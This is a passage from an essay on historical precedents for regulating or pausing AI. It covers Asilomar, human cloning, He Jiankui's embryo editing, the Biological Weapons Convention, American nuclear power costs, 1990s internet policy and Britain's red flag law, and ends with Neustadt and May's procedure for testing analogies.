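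Berg doubted that his approach would work once companies were involved. He told Grace that publicly funded scientists need to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive. He also thought the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition is fiercer. By Berg's standard, frontier AI is well past the stage at which a conference like Asilomar would help, and Stanford's patent application suggests that biology was nearly past it in 1975.

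Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary summit called the Spirit of Asilomar. Historians and bioengineers organised it, and Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner on genetic engineering, attended as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders". Participants issued appeals about the risks of combining AI with biotechnology, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. They came from a wider range of backgrounds than the 1975 participants, but none of them could set conditions on most AI funding.

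Comparisons with genetic research became more common in 2026 as heads of AI companies began to call for a slowdown. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked whether these executives could follow the geneticists' example, and described the obstacle as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists of 1974 were competing too, for discoveries and prizes, but each could turn to other experiments during the pause, and they had been promised a meeting early the next year.

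### What to copy

The moratorium is decent evidence that rivals will briefly hold back from a few specified activities while someone works out the rules. It is weak evidence that they would accept a long or general halt, since Watson turned against even this one within months. An AI pause modelled on it would apply to particular kinds of training or research and have an end date, and specific people would be responsible for writing the rules in the meantime.

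The NIH's part is harder to reproduce. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so a public research agency that attached safety conditions to its grants would mostly reach universities. Governments have other leverage, for example as customers, but a company with enough other customers can do without a government contract more easily than it can do without permission to operate, which Cambridge controlled.

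Local law has an obvious weakness as a model for AI, because an AI system trained in one state can do harm in any other, whereas the people of East Cambridge lived beside the laboratories and shared their sewers. A city health officer would also not know what to inspect. Cambridge could insist on its rules because Biogen wanted to be near two particular universities. For AI, a state or country with a large market or a concentration of researchers is more likely to have that leverage. The Cambridge case gives such a government some reason to doubt companies' threats to leave, and suggests that companies may care more about settled rules than lenient ones.

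In *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, Dobie (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have asked Congress for independent audits, evaluators inside their laboratories and a government power to block unsafe models. These requests are closer to what Biogen accepted in Cambridge than to the popular version of Asilomar. Dobie remarks that people who present a threat rarely ask anyone to stop them. Berg and his colleagues came close in 1974, when they asked a government agency for guidelines and, in the same letter, promised to put off the experiments themselves.

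## Cloning, gene editing and biological weapons as technologies given up

The biologists of 1974 stopped for months and always meant to start again. People who want to halt advanced AI, or slow it substantially, need examples of longer restraint, and look for them among technologies that humanity seems to have given up. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has more than 31,000 signatories, asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It said that society had "hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects". A note lists human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make germs more dangerous) and eugenics.

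Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, often cites cloning. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that people could have made a fortune from cloning humans, but that after discussion in the 1970s scientists and the public decided it was disgusting. He said it became "super stigmatized and eventually banned", and he thinks people can do the same with superintelligence.

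Eugenics is an odd item on the letter's list, since American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws before the practice fell out of favour. The American pause in gain-of-function research covered only government funding for work on certain viruses, and it ended after three years. Cloning and germline editing are better examples. Biological weapons, which the letter leaves out, may be the hardest test of whether a technology can be given up, because rival armies wanted them.

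In 1998 Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel, wrote, "Whatever can be done, will be done." One technology that people could have built but chose not to is enough to refute him. Tegmark has to show more with these cases, because he expects that what stopped cloning could also stop AI.

### Human cloning

Tegmark's chronology is misleading. People debated cloning in the 1970s, but nobody could clone an adult mammal until scientists at the Roslin Institute produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and most of the bans came after that.

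To make Dolly, the scientists fused cells from a ewe's udder with eggs from which they had removed the DNA. From 277 attempts they got 29 embryos good enough to put into surrogate mothers, and one lamb, a success rate of 0.4 per cent per egg or about 3 per cent per embryo transferred. At that rate, a doctor trying to clone a person would have needed hundreds of eggs and dozens of attempts at pregnancy, with a serious risk that any child would be ill.

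Governments reacted quickly but not uniformly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in 1997, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never agreed, because senators were divided over whether to also ban the cloning of embryos for stem-cell research. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, though some states ban it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical trials, says anyone who wants to try needs its permission.

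The same dispute ended an attempt to negotiate a treaty. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration calling on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China opposed cloning babies but voted against the declaration because it might cover stem-cell research. Nearly every government agreed that cloning babies was wrong, yet they still failed to produce a treaty, which suggests that general alarm about superintelligence may not be enough to produce one either.

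"Eventually banned" is therefore true of many countries, but not of the United States at the federal level. It is also unclear how much the bans achieved. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf describes how *WIRED* magazine repeatedly told its readers between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was coming whatever governments did. A cover story in February 2001 predicted it within 12 months. Karpf thinks the magazine misunderstood how science works. A university team would have had to deceive its ethics board and risk every member's career on a procedure that had taken 277 tries in sheep. Private investors seldom pay for research that uncertain, so withholding public money had a large effect.

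Hardly anyone wanted a clone, either. Infertile couples could already use donated eggs or sperm, and The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues for a ban, describes cloning to produce children as "not part of any respectable research agenda". The would-be cloners of 2001 never showed that they had many customers, though Tegmark assumes they could have made a fortune.

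Technical difficulty explains the lack of human cloning less well than it used to. Scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem-cell research in 2013, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two healthy monkeys cloned from the cells of a fetus, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogates. A determined clinic could probably attempt to clone a human now, though a terrible number of pregnancies would fail. Nobody has credibly reported doing so, which suggests that disgust and the law deter people to some extent, but demand is so low that neither deterrent has been seriously tested.

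In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas observes that restraint has been easier where a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI differs most from cloning, gene editing and biological weapons in that companies can sell every improved model, which gives them a reason to develop the next one even if they have doubts about the previous one.

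### He Jiankui's experiment

Germline editing is a better test because many scientists are able to do it. Most of the work uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus usually needs to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born later.

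The medical case for the edits was weak, since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and one of the twins kept a working copy of the gene. He Jiankui told a reporter in January 2026 that all three children were "healthy, beautiful babies", but according to Zimmer (2026) nobody independent has ever evaluated them.

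Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* recounts that a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The charge was practising medicine illegally. China had guidelines against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but no criminal law against it. It passed one only after the trial, and that law also covers cloned embryos.

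The norm against editing babies did not stop He Jiankui, but as far as anyone knows, no other scientist has followed him. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely told the Financial Times (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands" of scientists could have done the experiment if they had had "the money and stupidity". If Greely is right that so many had the skill, fear of disgrace or prison probably held many of them back.

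They also had little reason to try. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that these couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025), from a professional society for cell and gene therapy, predicted that editing would not reach clinics soon because it lacked a good use, political support and a way to make money.

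### Companies return to the embryo

By then several entrepreneurs had decided that embryo editing could be profitable. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, who co-founded a biotechnology company, said that curing disease was the wrong reason to edit embryos. Undark reports that he thought nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Editing may not be able to produce them, because many genes each affect intelligence slightly, but a company can still raise money on the hope that it will.

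Three American start-ups took up embryo editing that year. One of them, led by Cathy Tie, first called itself the Manhattan Project. Progress Educational Trust's *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* quotes the company's claim that an American ban "would simply push it to countries with less regulatory oversight". Opponents of an AI pause make the same argument about China. Tie's company and another, Bootstrap Bio, soon closed. A news item reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to lack of money and internal conflict. Tie has since started a new company with similar aims.

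The third, Preventive, has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). The company says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe. KQED reported that its backers include the family office of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that its executives have said privately that they know of an interested couple. So the head of a leading AI company is putting money into a technology that campaigners for an AI pause say society has stopped.

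Fortune counts 70 countries that still outlaw embryo editing or block it by restricting funds. In the United States, the barrier is a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It forbids the FDA to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it would lapse if Congress left it out. Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of the Asilomar model, told Undark that the paragraph had "held a line" and allowed time for debate. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and some observers told Michigan Public (2025) that the Trump administration might loosen the American rules.

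The technical argument for waiting is also getting weaker. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on embryos not intended for pregnancy. The group avoided the heavy damage that CRISPR had done in its earlier work. But many of the embryos were mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells, and a clinic cannot rule this out by testing a few cells. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that Egli's group may have broken it. Egli says clinical use would be premature.

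Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want at least ten more years without edited babies because safety is unproven, there is no medical need and ethical questions are unsettled. Better tools could resolve the safety concern, and customers who want taller or cleverer children do not care about medical need. Germline editing is under a moratorium that has lasted so far, with one known breach, and has not been permanently given up.

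Limits on frontier AI should be easier to monitor than limits on embryo editing. A small team with modest equipment can edit an embryo, whereas training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that governments would have few companies to watch. The professional incentives are much less favourable, because an AI researcher who builds a more capable model can expect a rise in pay and reputation, while a biologist who edits a baby's genes risks prison and the contempt of colleagues. Tegmark's campaign to stigmatise superintelligence is partly an attempt to change these incentives, and the case of He Jiankui is some evidence that stigma can work on scientists.

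### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. This ended a programme that had run since the Second World War. Trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that clouds of germs could infect animals over a wide area, so Nixon was giving up weapons that appeared to work.

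Nixon's reasons were mostly strategic, as Jonathan Tucker showed in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes them awkward on a battlefield. The United States could do without them because it could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Germs were also cheap, so by perfecting them the Americans risked showing poorer countries how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also wanted credit for arms control while critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Moral revulsion contributed too.

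The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it provides for no inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

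They had received a strong hint ten years earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon's government to give up germ weapons, at first found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the week of the leak. They reported in a 1994 paper in *Science* that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Even experts had disputed the cause of the Soviet programme's best-known accident for over a decade.

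The American half of this story is less useful for AI. Nixon had a substitute for germs, but no government has one for advanced AI, which could also bring economic gains that anthrax never could. The Soviet half applies directly, because it shows the danger of a ban that relies on trust. Inspectors face a similar problem in biology and AI, since a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax and a data centre that serves customers can also train a forbidden model. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector who found one would not know what its owner was training, so a treaty would have to provide for checks inside.

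### Imperfect restraint

Defenders of the argument from abandoned technologies can accept nearly all of these corrections. Maas concedes that the record of restraint is imperfect and the motives mixed, but he argues that the record is better than people expected at the time, or than a calculation of national interest would predict. He also thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that exist. In a forum comment, he said he had listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed investigation.

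This is a good answer to writers such as Tallarita, who studied only the atomic bomb, but a long list can mislead too. Maas includes the failed Strategic Computing Initiative and electric cars. Electric cars competed strongly with petrol cars in the 1900s but soon declined, and their batteries were a serious handicap. Neither example shows anyone giving up a technology because it was dangerous. Maas acknowledges that the reasons for restraint are often hard to establish, so the number of cases matters less than how many still count as restraint when examined closely.

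Sceptics misread the historical record as seriously as Tegmark does, but in the opposite direction, when they treat one violation as proof that a rule is worthless or that restraint is impossible. The Soviet programme was an enormous breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the American programme did end, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. He Jiankui broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies, and the reaction probably strengthened that norm for several years.

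Whether partial restraint would be enough for AI depends on the danger. If ten companies could build a system that criminals might misuse, and nine of them declined, there would probably be less misuse. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, a single company could build it and the other nine would only have delayed it, though the delay could greatly help people working on ways to control such a system. The norm against edited babies, by contrast, could survive He Jiankui's breach of it because the harm he did was confined to three children and, perhaps, their descendants.

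## Nuclear power, the internet and the red flag law as warnings against regulation

Campaigners for a pause in AI look for technologies that people gave up. Their opponents cite American nuclear power and the British red flag law, which supposedly kept motor cars at walking pace, as cases where governments ruined a technology by regulating it too early. They also cite the internet of the 1990s as a technology that flourished because governments left it alone.

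### Nuclear power

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives. He attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a technology until they know it is safe. He claimed the principle's inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, and called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". The principle actually came from West German environmental policy, where air pollution was a main concern. ProPublica names Andreessen and Peter Thiel among the most powerful people who blame regulators for America's failure to build reactors, and notes that both have invested in nuclear energy.

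In the popular version, nuclear power was cheap until March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident frightened the public, regulators added many new rules, and the industry collapsed.

Orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before the accident. According to the US Energy Information Administration, utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972, 42 in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978. They eventually cancelled all 41 reactors ordered after 1973.

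Utilities put off nuclear plants partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered plants assuming this would continue. After the oil shock of late 1973, growth stopped for a year and then averaged less than half the old rate for the rest of the decade, and utilities put off coal plants as well.

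Higher interest rates also made reactors more expensive. A reactor earns nothing until it is finished, so its owner pays interest during construction on the money already spent. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over five years and borrows at 5 per cent, interest adds about 11 per cent to the cost. If construction takes ten years and the rate is 10 per cent, interest adds about 60 per cent. Construction times and interest rates both rose in the 1970s, and each increase made the other more expensive.

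Construction costs rose steeply even without interest. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) compares what utilities expected to pay with what they paid, per kilowatt of capacity and in 2006 dollars:

| Construction began | Utilities' estimate | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | $829 | $2,889 |
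| 1972–73 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

Even the early nuclear plants cost twice the estimate. Nuclear power had also looked cheaper than it was, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants in the 1960s at fixed prices to attract customers and lost heavily on them.

Regulators may still bear some of the blame, because the rules had been tightening for years before Three Mile Island. In 1971 a federal court made the Atomic Energy Commission carry out full environmental reviews before licensing plants. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which led to new fire rules. Builders often had to change half-finished plants.

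The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed these changes for quadrupling the real cost of a plant. He reported that a plant of a given size needed 41 per cent more steel, 27 per cent more concrete and 50 per cent more piping in the late 1970s than in the early 1970s. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and a critic of the industry, also thought stricter standards were the main cause. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) he calculated that the real cost of new nuclear plants rose 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, against 68 per cent for coal plants, which had to meet new pollution rules. But he considered many of the nuclear rules a reasonable response to hazards that engineers discovered as they built more and larger reactors.

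Later researchers put more of the blame on how companies built the plants. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in containment building costs. The two explanations overlap, since a rule that changes a design during construction also creates work for supervisors.

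Economists disagree about other countries too. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that costs rose more slowly in France than in the United States and fell in South Korea, which suggests that steep increases were avoidable. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues replied that Lovering's figures left out interest, and therefore much of the cost of delay.

So Andreessen's argument is defensible only if it rests on a different history, in which regulation did its damage before the accident and alongside falling demand and high interest rates. He could also point out that the coal burned in place of uranium killed people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, and more reactors would presumably have prevented more. Nobody can similarly estimate how many accidents the rules prevented.

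The nuclear case suggests that new rules cost the most when they arrive after construction has begun, which is a narrower lesson for AI than "regulation kills". AI companies release models every few months, so legislators can usually apply a new requirement to the next model without making anyone rebuild the last one. A rule that held up a finished data centre would be closer to the nuclear case.

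The nuclear story is also affecting nuclear policy again. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims that they urgently need power have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider long-standing approaches to radiation safety.

### The internet

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a hearing on AI on 8 May 2025 by urging Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet". He described regulation that was "intentionally and decisively a light touch", credited it with record productivity and investment by 2000, and said that Europe fell behind because of its heavy rules (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Altman, one of the witnesses, agreed that what had happened with the internet needed to happen again.

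Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Cruz defended the idea with the same history, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that America's choice of a light touch "was critical and benefited America massively". Opponents answered that states are useful places to test policies, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Texas Tribune (2025) that Congress could build on laws that states had already tested. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

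Cruz began his history in the early 1990s, when the government had already been paying for the internet for more than twenty years. The Pentagon's research agency funded ARPANET, which linked its first computers in 1969. It also funded work on the protocols the internet still uses. From 1986 to 1995, the National Science Foundation spent about $200 million on NSFNET, which connected universities across the country. The foundation restricted commercial traffic on its backbone until the early 1990s, so Cruz could fairly say that businesses flourished once the government relaxed a rule.

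Telephone regulation mattered at least as much. AT&T, the national monopoly, used to forbid customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. In the Carterfone decision of 1968, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that customers could attach any device that did not harm the network, which eventually let people connect their own modems. In 1980 the FCC decided not to regulate services that processed data over telephone lines, but it still regulated the lines themselves and made the big telephone companies sell outside firms access on fair terms.

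Three years later, the FCC exempted those firms from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. As a result, Americans in 1996 could often stay online for hours for the price of one local call, while most Europeans paid by the minute. Internet companies faced little regulation partly because the FCC heavily regulated the companies that owned the wires.

Congress was regulating the internet too. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Cruz cites as deregulation, made local telephone companies open their networks to competitors. It also criminalized sending "indecent" material to children online, a provision the Supreme Court struck down in 1997.

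The same act contained Section 230, which prevents a website from being treated as the publisher of what its users post. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its forums. Section 230 moved the liability to the user. In 1998 Congress protected websites from copyright claims if they removed infringing material when the owner complained. It also required them to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) cites the government's antitrust case against Microsoft as another way Washington intervened.

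### What Clinton signed

The best evidence for the popular version is the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which President Clinton released on 1 July 1997. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and it told governments to avoid "undue restrictions". According to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), Ira Magaziner, who directed the work, called the framework a commitment by government not to act.

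But the text in the Clinton White House archive also reports that many businesses and consumers were wary of the internet "because of the lack of a predictable legal environment". Magaziner's team wanted governments to supply one, with rules on contracts, copyright and fraud. They called consumer protection "an area where government action is appropriate", and warned that they would reconsider self-regulation if it failed to protect privacy. They also wanted an independent regulator to keep telephone networks open, and all the states to adopt uniform laws on electronic contracts.

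One of Cruz's two mistakes about this period is a harmless error about the type of document Clinton signed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" for a light touch. Clinton actually signed a memorandum, published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997). It gave agencies 13 instructions, including one to make sure that someone developed ways to protect children's privacy.

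The more important mistake is Cruz's statement at the May hearing that Congress had enacted a "10-year Internet tax moratorium" in 1998 so that state laws would not break up the market. In the Internet Tax Freedom Act, Congress agreed to only a three-year moratorium and appointed a commission to study the question. It later extended the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016. The act also covered only certain taxes, and states could still enforce their fraud and consumer protection laws against internet companies. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* cites the act as a precedent for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but the act as passed in 1998 is a precedent only for a brief and narrow one.

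The contrast with Europe is also weak because most of the major European rules came long after American companies had grown dominant, so they cannot explain how those companies got ahead. Kraus accepts that some earlier rules, such as a 2002 directive on online privacy, may have discouraged investment. He finds Cruz's complaint about patchworks of rules more convincing, because a European start-up had to deal with many languages and national legal systems.

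A more careful defender of the light touch could start from Anupam Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), which argues that American internet companies beat their foreign rivals largely because Congress and the courts limited their liability for copyright infringement and for what users posted, and required little of them on privacy. If he is right, lenient rules did help, but legislators and judges had to make them. No equivalent of Section 230 clearly covers AI companies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect what a generative AI system writes. If Congress passes no law on AI, courts will decide who is liable for the harm it does, as the New York court did with Prodigy.

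In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, but six months later states were passing more of them, though narrower than their earlier attempts, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, the same period as the real moratorium of 1998. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of state laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override the states since Trump's order, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

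Internet history gives Londono some support. Section 230 and the children's privacy law both overrode conflicting state laws, and companies benefited from having one rule for the whole country. But in both cases Congress replaced the state laws with a federal rule. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws without a general federal AI law to replace them, and the 1990s offer much less support for that.

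### The red flag law

In August 2018 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, wanted to loosen the limits on who could own online banks. He told an audience in Seoul that a British law had required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every car, and that Britain had therefore fallen behind in an industry it could have led. Kyprianou, in a blog post for the Open University's law school, likewise calls the law a "crushing blow" to the early car industry. The same story can be used to warn against regulating AI early.

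The red flag law was written for steam engines that hauled loads and worked on farms, not for cars. Parliament passed it as the Locomotive Act in 1865, twenty years before Carl Benz built his first car. The engines could weigh 14 tons, and they frightened horses and damaged roads and bridges. The act limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag and reduced the walker's distance to 20 yards, though some counties still required flags.

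*The growth of motor traffic*, part of the 1963 British government report *Traffic in Towns*, says the red flag law was meant to protect railways from competition, but historians dispute this. An earlier act, in 1861, came out of negotiations in which engine makers and farmers asked for a clear right to use the roads.

The law did apply to cars when they arrived, because it covered any vehicle that moved by steam "or other mechanical power". In January 1896 magistrates in Kent fined Walter Arnold, who sold Benz cars, for offences that included driving through a village at about 8 miles an hour with nobody walking in front. That November a new act exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and set them a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which officials cut to 12. Motorists celebrated with a run from London to Brighton. Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Flag* (2014) corrects the common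 belief that the run marked the end of the red flag requirement.

There is evidence that the law did harm. Edward Butler, an English engineer, exhibited plans for a petrol tricycle in 1884 and built one a few years later. He gave up in 1890, explaining that "the authorities do not countenance its use on the roads". Autocar estimates that Britain had perhaps six cars in 1895 and no manufacturer of its own. The economic historian Foreman-Peck concludes in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that the restrictions markedly reduced the incentive to invent until 1896, by which time foreign firms had a lead.

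His figures also show how quickly Britain recovered. Between 1895 and 1904, 334 British firms began making cars, against 322 in France. Only 94 did so in Germany, where the car was invented and there was no such national law. France still made far more cars than Britain at first, but it also had better roads.

Other historians think the law hardly mattered, and blame the large engineering firms for staying out of the business and the smaller ones for caring more about craftsmanship than production. In 1900, according to Veteran Car Run, John Scott Montagu, a motorist and member of Parliament, instead blamed unsound finance and company boards that lacked practical motorists. The law's most likely effect was a delay of several years, which the government report of 1963 also suggests. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

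Supporters of AI regulation also simplify the history of the car. In *The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable* (2023), Bill Gates wrote that people did not ban cars after the first crash but adopted speed limits, safety standards and other rules of the road. In Britain, however, a speed limit already applied when cars arrived, and Parliament had to raise it before the industry could grow.

The problem in 1895 arose because Parliament had written a broad definition for one machine and left it in force when a very different one appeared. The closest match today is probably in transport, where, as Kraus notes, many American rules are written for vehicles with a human operator. This supports part of Cruz's programme, his proposed SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that get in the way of AI. It does not support a ban on new state laws, since old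 rules caused the trouble. Legislators could reduce the risk of new laws becoming outdated by giving them an expiry date, or by letting a regulator revise technical definitions.

### Rules that helped

Nuclear power and the red flag law show that badly designed rules can do harm, including to people who never learn what they missed. The internet had rules throughout, and some of them helped it grow, so it does not show that an absence of rules produces success.

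Choosing only these three cases is also a selection error, because it leaves out counterexamples. In the 1920s American aircraft makers and airlines asked Congress to regulate them, because they thought the public would not fly until someone licensed pilots and inspected planes. Congress agreed in 1926. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, and her delay kept it off the American market. Cambridge's strict rules on recombinant DNA did not drive biotechnology firms away.

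These examples are as hand-picked as Andreessen's and Cruz's, so they do not show that regulation usually helps. But they do mean a legislator has to ask what a particular AI rule would require, when it would take effect and who could change it. A bill requiring companies to publish their safety tests, for example, would have little in common with an order to rebuild a half-finished reactor.

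## Procedures for checking an analogy

A legislator may hear that regulation ruined nuclear power, and then that regulation led the public to start flying. Both cases are hand-picked, and the legislator has no obvious way to weigh them. The Harvard historian Ernest May and political scientist Richard Neustadt devised a procedure for officials in this position.

The diagnosis came first, in May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), which Gavin's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) summarises. May thought that beliefs about history often influence foreign policy but that officials "ordinarily use history badly", usually by seizing on something recent and expecting it to happen again. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, was so anxious to avoid Woodrow Wilson's mistakes after the First World War that he worried too much about a German or Japanese revival and too little about the Soviet Union. Despite recognising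 this problem, May wrongly predicted in the same book, "with highest confidence", that the next ten years would not bring another round of the Cold War.

Neustadt, who had advised three presidents, and May later taught a course called Uses of History. According to Harvard Kennedy School, they assumed that officials would always draw on the past, and tried to make them aware of this reflex so that they could control it. The course led to the book *Thinking in Time* (1986). Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, quotes the modest hope that its practices "could at least protect against common mistakes".

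### The steps in order

A staff member starts by asking for the story. Neustadt and May named this the Goldberg Rule after Avram Goldberg, who ran the Stop & Shop store chain. Active History's *Tell me the story* (2010) explains that Goldberg got to the real issue by asking his managers for the story, when most bosses would have asked what the problem was.

The Carter administration skipped this step, with serious consequences. In the summer of 1979, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, a senator told President Carter of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba, in breach of the agreements that followed the missile crisis. Satellite photographs showed Soviet units there, and another senator demanded that they leave. Only later did officials find that the troops had been in Cuba since 1962. Kennedy had asked the Soviet government to remove them and had let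 the matter drop when it refused. When an American official explained the mistake to Anatoly Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin asked how he could get anyone in the Kremlin to believe it. The row took up months in which Carter might have got an arms control treaty through the Senate, and he gave up on the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Next, the staff member makes three lists, headed Known, Unclear and Presumed. In 1979, the presence of the troops would have gone under Known, their date of arrival under Unclear, and the claim that they broke an agreement under Presumed, though senators were treating that claim as known.

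Once someone mentions a historical analogy, the staff member lists its similarities to the present case and its differences. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's rule of thumb that a group with fewer than three of each should keep talking. Neustadt and May thought such a list might have restrained President Truman in Korea. He compared the North Korean invasion of 1950 to the aggression of the 1930s, when the League of Nations had failed to drive invaders back. That comparison supported restoring the border, but Truman went on to invade the North, which brought China into the war.

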